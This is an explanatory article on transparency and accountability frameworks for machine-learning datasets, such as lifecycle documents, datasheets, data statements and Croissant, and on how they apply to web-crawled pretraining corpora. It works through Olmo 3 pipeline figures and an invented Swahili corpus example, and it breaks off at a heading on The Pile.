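# Transparency frameworks for machine-learning datasets and their application to pretraining corpora

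## Accountability and pretraining data: the background

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, a developer gathers several thousand emails, pays people to mark each one as spam or not, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's numerical settings, called parameters, until its output agrees with the marks. The developer keeps some of the marked emails out of training to test the finished filter on new messages. If the people who marked the emails made systematic mistakes, the filter will usually repeat them.

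Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained on a different kind of dataset, called the pretraining corpus. It is a very large body of text, most of it from the web. During pretraining, the first phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer. The corpus's builders measure it in tokens, the short units (a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark) into which software splits text before a model processes it. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, estimates that one token covers about four characters, and the ratio for English is similar.

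Builders of datasets have often left little record of how they made them. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) attribute this largely to incentives, because researchers win prizes and publications for new models while the people who collect, clean and label data get little credit. As an example of the harm this neglect can do, Hutchinson and colleagues cite predictive policing systems in the United States whose data reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt police work. Drawing on software engineering, they propose five documents, one for each stage of a dataset's life, each with a named owner. Much of their proposal concerns data that people collect and label on purpose, whereas pretraining corpora are put together differently.

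### How builders turn a web crawl into a corpus

The raw material is a web crawl, an automated collection of web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, runs the largest public one. It gives away more than 300 billion pages, according to its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. The crawl announced in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) took two weeks. It holds 2.20 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, from 34.2 million registered domains (names such as wikipedia.org), but is still only a selection from the web.

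The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, gives counts for most steps from crawl to corpus in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the language model of that name. The team started from 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from the end of 2024. A web page arrives as code, with menus and other clutter around the main text, so the first step is text extraction, in which software removes the code and keeps the readable text.

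Next, the team's software filtered out pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, were highly repetitive, or contained common spam phrases. It also dropped documents that a language classifier did not identify as English. These tests are crude but run quickly on hundreds of billions of documents.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, took three passes. The first found exact copies by computing a short fingerprint from each document, and kept one document per fingerprint. The second used MinHash to find near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. MinHash gives each document a compact signature and estimates from the signatures how much text two documents share. The third searched within documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, and preserved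 at least one occurrence. Repetition of that sort is easy to miss. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model, describes a drop-down menu of month names that recurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and states that only exact substring matching could expose it.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left |
|---|---|
| After text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
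| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The final step is mixing, or deciding how much text to use from each source. The *Olmo 3* team started with a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens, made up of web text, academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and encyclopedia articles. To choose the proportions, they trained many very small models on different mixes, scored each one on a set of tests, and fitted equations that predict the scores from the proportions. The resulting mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76 percent of them from the web. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the pool to 4.51 trillion in the mix. Code grew from 137 billion to 409 billion, so much of it was repeated about three times in training.

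Other builders take much the same steps, though the order varies. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also extracted, filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl pages, and trained its model on 20.7 trillion tokens in all. For *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed exact copies before applying any quality rules. Removing those copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

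### Accountability and its three phases

A person or team chose the blocklist, the length limits and the proportions of the mix, and holding them accountable takes more than finding out what they chose. Much of the later literature on accountability draws on the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

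An accountability relationship has three phases: information, discussion and consequences. Suppose the builder of a corpus publishes its list of blocked websites, and a sexual-health charity finds its own site there, presumably because someone took it for pornography. The charity now has information. If it can ask why the site is on the list, and the builder has to answer, there is discussion. Consequences follow if a bad answer harms the builder, for example through a fine, a forced correction or an embarrassing news story. Publishing the list makes the builder transparent, but the builder isn't accountable if it can ignore every letter about it.

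This is why Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a synonym for it. Openness, he writes, "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". Scholars disagree about whether the last phase belongs in the definition, since some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it an actor hands over information but commits itself to nothing. However, he uses the broader term "consequences" to include forums such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The broader term seems better for datasets too, because much of the pressure on their builders is informal.

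Hutchinson and colleagues adopt the same three phases but deal almost entirely with the information phase. They use *account* to mean a record that a forum needs before it can discuss anything, and they call such records necessary but not sufficient. For example, the *Manacá-1B* developers did not search for duplicates across their three sources, and they recorded that decision and explained that the sources cover different domains and had each already been curated. An outsider who finds duplicates in the corpus can then challenge that reasoning.

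It is less clear who the forum for a pretraining corpus would be. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) would include the people a system harms, their representatives, journalists, public officials and professional societies. For a web corpus, the forum could include everyone who has published a page, and very few of them know they have anything to ask about.

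### Three barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four features of computing that let harm occur without anyone taking responsibility for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied all four to machine learning. Hutchinson and colleagues apply three to datasets. They leave out the fourth as beyond their scope, which is the software industry's practice of owning products while disclaiming liability for them.

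The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that no one can say whose decision caused the harm. Corpus builders constantly reuse one another's work. The mix in *OPEN-1B* (2026), about 450 billion tokens, combines four public collections. Its builders relied on the collections' existing filters and ran no deduplication of their own. They state that near-copies shared by the two large web collections in the mix, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, therefore remain. Suppose that a defamatory page survives in both. Its author wrote it, Common Crawl collected it, two teams designed filters that let it through, and a fourth group combined the results. The chain can be longer. The physics and mathematics papers in the *Olmo 3* corpus came from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from RedPajama. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through such chains as a technical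 challenge that people can meet. Tracing depends on each team having kept records.

Unintended artefacts are what Nissenbaum called "bugs", faults that developers excuse as "natural hazards of any substantial system". In a dataset, they are properties that nobody asked for or noticed. One common filtering rule discards a page when its ratio of alphabetic characters falls below 0.8, which is a reasonable way to catch garbled text. Li and colleagues found that it also discarded valuable pages of mathematics and science, because formulas contain few letters. They lowered the threshold to 0.26, loosened or dropped seven other rules, and exempted pages that a classifier had marked as mathematics, science or code from all the rules. These changes kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, compared with 12.7 billion under the conventional settings. Cooper and colleagues observe that the line between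 an inevitable bug and a negligent one moves as tools improve, and this rule is an example. Now that the loss has been measured, builders have less excuse for not knowing about it.

People make the computer a scapegoat when they blame it for what other people decided. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With datasets, the excuse may be that "the data" are biased or that a model did the selecting. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 500,000 documents, trained a much smaller model to imitate the labels, and used the small model to score their whole collection. They removed 11 billion documents that fell below the threshold on any one of four scores (for writing, coherence, completeness and safety). Li and colleagues describe this process openly and don't blame the models. But if a website's owner asked why its pages were missing, the answer "The model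 gave them a low score" would be true and would still leave out the people who chose GPT-4o to label the documents, chose the four qualities and set the thresholds.

### Labelled datasets and web crawls

A firm that wants software to sort customer complaints by subject might take 5,000 complaints from its own files and hire twenty annotators to read and label them. The firm knows where every complaint came from, wrote the annotators' instructions, and can ask an annotator about a strange label. A manager could read all the complaints in two weeks. Documents with named owners suit this kind of work well.

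A crawl of billions of pages has no annotators to ask about the data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes annotators from "data subjects", the people whose writing fills web corpora, in many cases without their consent or even their knowledge. Annotators follow someone's instructions, whereas a person who posted on a forum in 2014 wrote without instructions, for the forum's other readers.

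Hutchinson and colleagues warn that even the builders of labelled datasets sometimes do not know who did the labelling. They also note that ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the late 2000s, had problems that nobody identified until 2019. Still, whoever commissions labels could have recorded who made them and under what instructions, whereas the builder of a web corpus mostly never had the equivalent information.

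Keeping records of a pretraining corpus is difficult partly because of its scale. A person spending one second on each of the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after deduplication in *Olmo 3* would need just over 300 years. Builders therefore use rules to decide which documents to keep, and check a sample of them. They can record the rules and the sample, but for most individual documents, no person ever had a reason to keep or remove them.

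The other is provenance, which covers where a piece of data came from, who made it, and how and on what terms the builder obtained it. A crawl supplies an address and a date, but often little else that a builder can rely on. Deduplication can obscure the original source further. The *Olmo 3* team kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, so the surviving copy of an article may be from a site that took it from somewhere else. No one can count on recovering the missing information from the trained model either. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training turns text into parameters that do not, by default, link back to the source documents.

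Developers can accept a smaller corpus in exchange for better provenance, as the *Manacá-1B* developers deliberately did. Their corpus has about 20 billion tokens, roughly 1/300 the size of the Olmo 3 mix, and its three sources are each openly licensed or in the public domain. But 73 percent of it is general web text, and its 33.7 million documents would take more than a year to look through at one second each.

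## The lifecycle framework: five documents with named owners

Software engineers usually work out what a program has to do, design it, write it, test it, and maintain it after release. They normally write a document at each stage of this sequence, which is called the software development lifecycle. Hutchinson and seven colleagues at Google apply the same scheme to datasets, with requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance as the stages. They give each document a named owner to address the problem of many hands. They justify applying the scheme by arguing that datasets are infrastructure and that making them is engineering.

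### Datasets as infrastructure

Datasets are infrastructure, like roads or computer networks. Many people share them and build on them, and mostly notice them when they fail. Dozens of teams may train models on the same collection of photographs, but few of them look into how it was put together. Hutchinson and colleagues compare datasets to the networks and data centres inside software companies. A company can count the clicks on a product but has no similar measure for the network underneath, so the people who run the network get attention mainly when it goes down.

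In 2021, Hutchinson and colleagues described a vicious circle in the documentation of benchmark datasets, the fixed collections on which researchers compare their models. Because everyone uses the same data, researchers write about the differences between the models. The dataset seems to need no explanation, so its builders document it poorly. Other people then see even less of the work behind it and value that work less. Hutchinson and colleagues also observed that papers about datasets alone rarely got past the reviewers at leading conferences, and that machine-learning textbooks gave data little or no space.

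Some of this has changed. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now has a track for datasets and benchmarks, and *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to making datasets, recommends the track's papers as a source of methods. The diagnosis that data work is undervalued also fits pretraining corpora less well than benchmarks. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models to choose the proportions of its mix, which suggests that it did not undervalue data. A company may also keep careful records of its corpus but keep them private, and more recognition for data workers would not make it release them.

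### Dataset work as engineering

The second claim starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is true, which is mainly what scientists want, and knowing how to do something, which is mainly what engineers want. Hutchinson and colleagues place datasets with engineering because people build them for particular purposes and must judge them by how well they serve those purposes. They also liken a dataset to an engineering model, which represents some features of reality, leaves out others, and can mislead. They take several rules for handling such models from the engineer Irfan Alvi, including treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", writing down its assumptions, and having independent people check it during and after development.

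Most of the case for the documents rests on this second claim. When people build a dataset for a purpose, others can fairly ask what the purpose was, which alternatives the builders rejected and who checked the result. If the builders had only found a collection of facts, they would owe others little more than its source.

However, software engineering also has bad habits. Hutchinson and colleagues report that maintenance is among the least popular jobs in software, and they describe a "hacker culture", common to programming and machine learning, in which people move fast and fix errors as they appear. A team with that culture could adopt the documents but fill them in carelessly. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore want employers to make writing requirements a recognised part of someone's job, instead of an extra task on a full schedule.

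Under the framework, teams have to return to earlier stages when assumptions fail or needs change. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* advises teams to run through the whole cycle quickly at first, because they will probably discover flaws in their requirements and design only later.

### The five documents

| Document | What its readers should learn | People with a role | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
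| Requirements specification | Whether anyone needs the data, for what uses, and with what properties | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer | Software requirements specification |
| Design document | Whether an existing dataset would do and, if not, how the team will meet the requirements | Design owner, domain experts, reviewer | Software design document |
| Implementation diary | How the team carried out the design, why it did so in that way, and what it had not foreseen | Implementation owner, people who create or label the data | Comments in program code |
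| Testing report | Whether the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Results of unit tests and security tests |
| Maintenance plan | How the team will find and fix errors and outdated data | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest data | Software maintenance plan |

Hutchinson and colleagues supply templates for the requirements specification, the design document and the testing report, but only describe the diary and the maintenance plan.

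A fictional example, with invented figures, shows how the documents fit together. A team in Nairobi wants to pretrain a small language model to help secondary-school pupils write in Swahili, and plans to take the text from Common Crawl.

### Requirements specification

The requirements owner writes down what data the team needs and why. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest six questions for each use, intended or not: who will use the data to make decisions, who those decisions will affect, and what will happen, where, when and why. The owner also meets with stakeholders and records where their needs conflicted and how the team settled the conflict, for example by letting someone in authority decide or by negotiating until everyone agreed.

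The template has separate headings for intended uses and for uses the dataset does not suit. The owner adds two or three mock examples of a record. Other headings cover the sources, the number and type of records, their distribution (for data about people, which people and in what numbers), processing, maintenance and sharing. Under several of these, the owner notes which trade-offs are acceptable. The template ends with a signature grid and a change log.

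Developers tend to start collecting data before the requirements are finished, and stakeholders may shape the requirements to fit an existing dataset. Both habits can spoil this stage.

In the invented example, Amina owns the requirements. She writes that at least 95 percent of the documents must be in Swahili and that the corpus should hold at least 3 million documents. Under "acceptable trade-offs", she notes that the team may accept a smaller corpus to meet the language requirement. Two teachers and a schoolbook publisher read and sign the draft, but none of them asks whether a page that mixes Swahili and English counts as "in Swahili".

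### Design document

The team records what it wants in the requirements and how it will get it in the design. Hutchinson and colleagues illustrate the difference with software that must return a sorted list. Sorted output is a requirement, while the choice of sorting method is a design decision. They want teams to separate the two so that nobody chooses a method before knowing what it is for.

The design owner first looks for existing datasets, since there is usually no good reason to build a new one if an old one would do. The template includes a table for comparing the planned dataset with the alternatives and a question about how the owner searched for them. The owner also lists acceptable and unacceptable correlations in the data, datasets that people should not combine with this one, and estimates of time and cost. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that anyone adapting the template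 imagine presenting the design and ask "what questions would you dread being asked?"

Juma, who owns the design in the invented example, finds two public collections with Swahili text. One is too small, and the other has no record of how its makers identified the language. He decides to run a language classifier, a program that scores each document from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be in Swahili, and to keep every document that scores at least 0.5. He records that he rejected a threshold of 0.8 because it would discard too many documents. A linguist reviews the plan.

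### Implementation diary

The implementation diary explains the choices a team made while building a dataset, much as comments explain choices that code alone does not make clear. Log files and program code often show what the team did, so Hutchinson and colleagues regard the reasons as the most important thing to write down. They would prefer a comment function inside the tools for collecting and labeling data. A team without one can keep a dated diary, or block each decision until someone has justified it in an issue tracker.

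They also point to clinical research, where data-integrity standards require people to make records at the time of the event and show who made them. A diary reconstructed six months later would not meet those standards.

Neema carries out Juma's design. She discovers that the classifier gives low scores to many Swahili news articles because the menus around them are in English. She changes the order of the steps so that the classifier scores only the main text, and records the date, the change and the reason. Without this entry, a later reader of her code could see the order of the steps but would have to guess the reason for it.

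### Testing report

Hutchinson and colleagues single out two types of test. In requirements testing, which software engineers also call acceptance testing, the tester checks the dataset against each stated requirement and ideally reports a pass or a fail. The evidence may be outside the dataset. If a requirement concerns consent, for example, the tester looks for records of how the team obtained consent.

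In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and looks for harm that the requirements did not cover. The tester might find private information about individuals, stereotyped associations with a group, errors that would embarrass the publisher, or material that a malicious user could exploit.

The template starts with a check on whether anyone still needs the data and whether the requirements are up to date. It then provides tables for the results of both types of test, with space for evidence. The tester also lists every untested requirement and the reason it wasn't tested, which makes it harder to skip an awkward test unnoticed.

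In the invented example, Baraka draws 400 documents at random from a corpus of 3.4 million and gives them to two fluent readers. They find that 368, or 92 percent, are in Swahili. Allowing for sampling error, the true share in the corpus is probably between 89 and 94 percent, so the corpus fails.

A result close to 95 percent would be harder to judge. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives a definition that helps here (SDLC is the software development lifecycle). Alenezi calls a pass/fail decision based on a sample a *validation gate*. The gate is statistically sound at level δ if

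Pr(accept | the system does not meet its specification) ≤ δ.

Suppose Baraka chooses δ = 5 percent. If he passed any sample with at least 380 Swahili documents out of 400, or 95 percent, a corpus just short of the requirement would pass more than half the time. To find a safer mark, he considers a corpus with exactly 5 percent of its documents in other languages. A sample of 400 from it contains 20 such documents on average, 13 or fewer about 6 percent of the time, and 12 or fewer about 3.6 percent of the time. He can therefore allow at most 12, which puts the pass mark at 388 Swahili documents, or 97 percent. With this stricter mark, a corpus that is 96 percent Swahili would fail about four times in five, even though it meets the requirement. A larger sample would reduce that risk.

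Baraka also reports that 14 of the 32 rejected documents mix Swahili and English. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that when it is hard to give a clear pass or fail, the requirement may be unclear, and this is such a case. Counting the mixed documents as Swahili would raise the total to 382, or 95.5 percent, which is above the figure in the specification but below Baraka's pass mark.

The team could now lower the requirement, accept mixed text, or filter again. Amina consults the teachers, who want pupils to see standard written Swahili, and adds to the specification that mixed documents do not count. The signatories approve the change, and she enters it in the log. Juma raises the classifier threshold to 0.8, which cuts the corpus to 2.8 million documents. That is below the size target, but the specification allows the trade-off. In a fresh sample of 400, the readers find 391 documents in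 Swahili, and the corpus passes. Meanwhile, an adversarial tester has found a classified-ads site with thousands of private phone numbers, and Neema removes the site from the corpus.

Critics can now challenge a specific part of the decision. For example, a youth magazine written in Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili with English and other languages, may object that the definition excludes its readers. Its editors would know that Amina wrote the definition at teachers' request and that nobody consulted the magazine.

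### Maintenance plan

Hutchinson and colleagues tell teams not to create a dataset if they can't afford to maintain it and can't accept the risks of leaving it unmaintained. Funders often pay for a new dataset but not for its upkeep, so the maintenance plan has to cover funding as well as tasks.

Hutchinson and colleagues borrow three categories of maintenance from software. Corrective maintenance fixes errors, and the maintainer keeps a searchable log of every edit. Adaptive maintenance preserves the properties in the specification as the world changes, which requires repeating the tests from time to time. Preventive maintenance deals with problems before they occur, such as a shortcut in the code that would be hard to undo later. Hutchinson and colleagues treat a request for the dataset to do something new as a fresh round of requirements. They also recommend tight control over sharing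 when people may contest the data, since nobody can recall every copy of a released dataset.

In the invented example, Neema becomes the maintainer. The plan gives an address for complaints, sets a 30-day limit for answering them, and sets aside two days of her time each month for three years. Whenever the team adds pages from a new crawl, Baraka repeats the test with 400 documents.

### Reviews, audits, premortems and postmortems

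Hutchinson and colleagues also want other people to review the documents. The requirements and the design each have a reviewer, and the team repeats reviews when circumstances change. In a broader internal audit, auditors set the scope, collect the documents, and assess them against the organisation's own policies and commitments. They can work faster and more thoroughly if the team wrote the five documents as the work progressed.

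Internal auditors still work for the organisation they examine, so although they are a forum in Bovens's terms, they may have reason to avoid embarrassing their employer. The framework leaves open when, if ever, an outsider should see the documents. The sharing heading in its requirements template concerns whether to share the data, not the documents, with "other teams within Google" or the public.

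A postmortem is a meeting after a failure to find out what went wrong. In a premortem, people meet before the work begins and imagine how it could fail. Both depend on agreement about what success would look like, which the requirements specification can provide. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend premortems during requirements analysis because they bring out gaps and vague wording. If Amina had asked the teachers to imagine a disappointing Swahili corpus, one of them might have complained about pages half in English, and the team would have had its definition before collecting anything.

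### Evidence and assumptions

Hutchinson and colleagues report no trial of the framework. They expect documentation to help most during maintenance, when people have left or forgotten what they did. However, they call for more empirical study of its costs and benefits. The closest evidence comes from similar schemes.

Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, offer templates for documenting data, models and applications under the European Union's AI Act. They draw on Hutchinson and colleagues, among others. They filled in the data template for skin-tone labels on customers' photographs. An online shop used these labels to check whether its size recommendations were fair. The completed template makes it easy to see that most of the customers have light skin, so a system might perform worse for others.

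They also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry. Eight worried about repeating the same information in different templates, and seven thought the full set would overwhelm someone with a single task. The interviews suggest that developers will mainly record what their tools can generate automatically while they code. In the implementation diary, a tool can record that Juma changed a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, but only a person can explain why. Busy developers may therefore leave out the entries that Hutchinson and colleagues value most.

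A datasheet is a set of written answers to standard questions about a finished dataset. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) searched ten datasheets for information that a requirements specification could use. On average, 88 percent of the sentences contained such information. That is encouraging, but they deliberately chose good datasheets and counted known limitations and conditions of use as relevant. They also found a lot of repetition, and design decisions mixed in with requirements.

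Another weakness of requirements extracted from a finished dataset is that the dataset tends to meet them already. The datasheet for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, states that its makers excluded images containing protected health information. Peng and colleagues turn this into a rule that such images "shall be excluded". The makers may well have intended this rule from the start, but the datasheet sentence only described what they did. If a team derived all its requirements this way, its dataset would pass nearly every test, and the tests would reveal little. This supports Hutchinson and colleagues' insistence on writing requirements first.

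The lifecycle framework assumes that a team plans its data collection and that someone can own each stage. Neither is certain even for ordinary research datasets. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed 25 datasets from NeurIPS using criteria from archives and libraries. One difficulty was deciding how much documentation a dataset's creators should be responsible for.

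A web crawl changes the order of the stages, because Common Crawl collected its pages before the builder of any particular corpus wrote a requirement. The Nairobi team couldn't keep a diary of that collection. The framework partly allows for this, since a tester can check an existing dataset against new requirements. Amina's team can therefore own its requirements, filters and tests, but it doesn't own the crawl and depends on other people's records for everything that happened before its own work.

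Hutchinson and colleagues concede that the idea of a dataset as a fixed object "breaks down" for systems that train continuously on new data. These systems instead use an automated pipeline, a series of programs through which data keeps flowing, and the team has to set up automatic tests of its output and alerts for when something goes wrong.

Alenezi builds a whole lifecycle on this situation. The goal is a condition that must hold at every moment *t*:

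*c*ₜ ∈ A(*S*ₜ) for all *t*.

Here *c*ₜ is the system at time *t*, including its code, data and model. *S*ₜ is the specification in force at that time, and A(*S*ₜ) is the set of all systems that meet it. Both the system and the specification can change. A corpus that passed in January may fail in June, even if it is unchanged, because the world has changed or the team has tightened the specification. Maintenance therefore becomes permanent instead of being the last stage. Alenezi acknowledges that researchers have not adequately measured how much such practices improve results.

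A builder normally freezes a pretraining corpus before training a model on it, so the difficulty arises mostly between versions. The Nairobi team could turn part of its testing report into a program that runs on every new crawl, but a person would still have to own the pass mark and the definition of Swahili.

### Later lifecycle proposals

Engineers of self-driving cars have adopted a stricter version. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) follow ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. They link every dataset requirement to the work that implements it and the tests that check it, so an engineer who changes the data can see which requirements the change affects.

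The framework also splits testing into verification, in which engineers check the dataset against its specification, and validation, in which they check whether it serves its intended use in realistic conditions. The Swahili corpus passed verification when the readers found 391 Swahili documents, but validation would mean finding out whether a model trained on it helps pupils write. The driving engineers have an advantage because they can describe the conditions in which a car will operate. If it will drive at night, a dataset without night-time images is incomplete.

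*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors a way to grade ownership. A team gets the lowest grade if it has not considered who will store, host, maintain, update and decommission the dataset, and a somewhat higher grade if it has people for only one or two of these tasks. Assessors separately check whether a working system for the tasks exists, so they can distinguish a plan from its execution.

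*AI Data Development* (Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris, 2025) has the most explicit scoring system. Its scorecard covers five areas: the data dictionary (a list that explains each field in the data), the collection process, composition, motivation and preprocessing. Dataset owners fill in a form without seeing how many points each answer is worth. Most answers are worth −1, 0 or 1, and an area's score is the average of its answers. Scores below 0.39 are red, those from 0.39 to 0.79 are yellow, and higher ones are green. Bahiru and colleagues tried the scorecard on a set of face photographs from the web (Labeled Faces in the Wild), two sets of medical records (MIMIC-IV and BCM-A), and data on about 26,000 people released from prison.

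| Dataset | Data dictionary | Collection | Composition | Motivation | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | −1.00 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Recidivism data | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.85 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| BCM-A | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

All four owners could explain why their dataset existed, but all four datasets scored red for collection, largely because information about consent and ethical review was missing. A maintainer can see where to start more quickly from these scores than from five long documents.

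But some of the numbers are unreliable. Bahiru and colleagues score the collection of the face photographs at 0.17 in their tables and −1.00 in their discussion. They gave BCM-A the lowest possible score for preprocessing because its owners supplied it raw, although in the discussion they call it ineligible for evaluation in that area. Averages can also hide serious gaps. Collection has eleven criteria, so a dataset that did perfectly on eight of them would get 0.45, a yellow, even if its makers had not notified people, obtained their consent or let them withdraw it.

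The scorecard has no separate area for design, testing or maintenance, so it covers less of the lifecycle than the 2021 framework. None of the four trial datasets is a web text corpus. A pretraining corpus would lose points for lack of consent, which is a real shortcoming, but it would also get −1 for having no labels, even though it does not need them.

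## Standard forms for describing a finished dataset

Writing five documents for one dataset is a lot of work, and builders more commonly fill in a standard form. The form describes what the finished dataset contains, how the builders collected it and what it is good for. The datasheet is the best-known form. Others are shorter, suit a particular field, or store the answers in a format that software can search.

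### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that datasets come with a document like the datasheet for a capacitor, which gives the part's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It lists about 50 questions for dataset builders in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Builders state, for example, who funded the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, how much the people who collected it were paid, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it is unsuitable for.

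Users can learn from a datasheet whether a dataset suits their task before they train on it. Builders should benefit too, because the questions prompt them to think about their assumptions and possible harm. Gebru and colleagues therefore want builders to read every question before they collect any data, and to answer each group of questions at the matching stage of the work. For example, a team that reads the question about consent before collecting data can still ask people for it, rather than only report later that it did not.

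Gebru and colleagues tested the questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. These teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when those questions had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead, so that dataset builders would not have to make legal judgements.

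The 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" says that a datasheet is not a tool for tracking provenance or versions and does not prove what a dataset contains. It also anticipates problems with data from websites and social media, because the people who build these datasets often have no way to ask the people in them for consent or demographic details.

### Data statements, nutrition labels and Data Cards

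Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed a form for language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). Dataset builders explain why they chose the texts and name the precise variety of language (Australian English, not just English). They also describe the people who spoke or wrote the texts, the people who labelled them, and the situation in which the speech or writing took place. A developer can use this information to predict whom a system will serve badly. If everyone in a collection of recordings is a young adult from Sydney, a speech recogniser trained on it may fail with older people from Glasgow. For a web crawl, though, nobody can describe the writers except in very general terms.

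*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), by Sarah Holland and colleagues, proposes a label modeled on those on food packaging, which gives a quick overview to someone comparing several datasets. People write some of its modules, such as the one on provenance, while software computes others, including summary statistics and plots of how pairs of variables relate. The computed modules work well for a table with columns such as age and income. Web text has no such columns, so a label for a pretraining corpus would need different statistics, for example on languages or websites.

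*Data Cards* (2022), by Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google, presents a form for readers with different levels of expertise. Dataset builders answer some questions with a short overview, others with technical detail, and the most detailed ones with explanations of particular decisions and assumptions. An executive can stop after the overview, while an engineer can read further. The explanations resemble the lifecycle framework's implementation diary more closely than anything in the other forms does.

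### Croissant

All of these forms are mainly prose, which makes it hard to compare thousands of datasets. Croissant is a machine-readable metadata format that gives each piece of information its own labelled field, so software can find, for example, every dataset of Swahili text whose licence allows commercial use. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar et al., 2024) extends Croissant to cover topics such as labelling, fairness and regulatory compliance, using a vocabulary based on earlier documentation forms.

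*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Croissant with 30 fields. Ten are basic, such as name, creator, licence and language. The other 20 belong to the responsible-AI extension and include the collection method, known biases, sensitive personal information and the maintenance plan. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large sites for sharing datasets, support the format. NeurIPS required the responsible-AI fields for all dataset submissions in 2026.

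A conference can easily enforce such a rule with a program that detects empty fields, but the program can't distinguish a thoughtful paragraph about bias from a careless one.

### Decisions that the forms lose

A form that describes a finished dataset leaves out much of how it was made. The table compares the datasheet, the most detailed of the general forms, with the stages of the lifecycle framework.

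| Stage | What a datasheet covers | What it does not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Purpose, intended gap, funder | Numerical targets, acceptable trade-offs, conflicts between stakeholders |
| Design | Sampling strategy | Rejected alternatives |
| Implementation | Cleaning steps, software, people involved | Reasons for each step, surprises along the way |
| Testing | Known errors and noise | Pass marks, failed tests, untested requirements |
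| Maintenance | Maintainer, contact, updates, list of errors | Money and time set aside for the work |

A datasheet for the invented Swahili corpus from the previous section would give the corpus's size and the classifier threshold, and a careful author might add the result of the final test. Nothing in the form would prompt the author to mention that an earlier version had failed its test, or that Amina had then decided not to count documents that mix Swahili and English. The editors of the Sheng magazine could find out that their pages were missing, but the datasheet would not give them any reasoning to challenge.

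These forms also record ownership less precisely than the lifecycle documents, which name an owner for each stage. A datasheet names the dataset's creators and maintainers. Croissant has fields for the creator, the publisher and the cleaning steps, but none for who chose a step or why.

Builders who answer a datasheet's questions while they are making the dataset, as Gebru and colleagues recommend, will lose less information. They may still replace an early answer with a later one, and because a datasheet does not track versions, readers will see only the last answer.

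### The Pile

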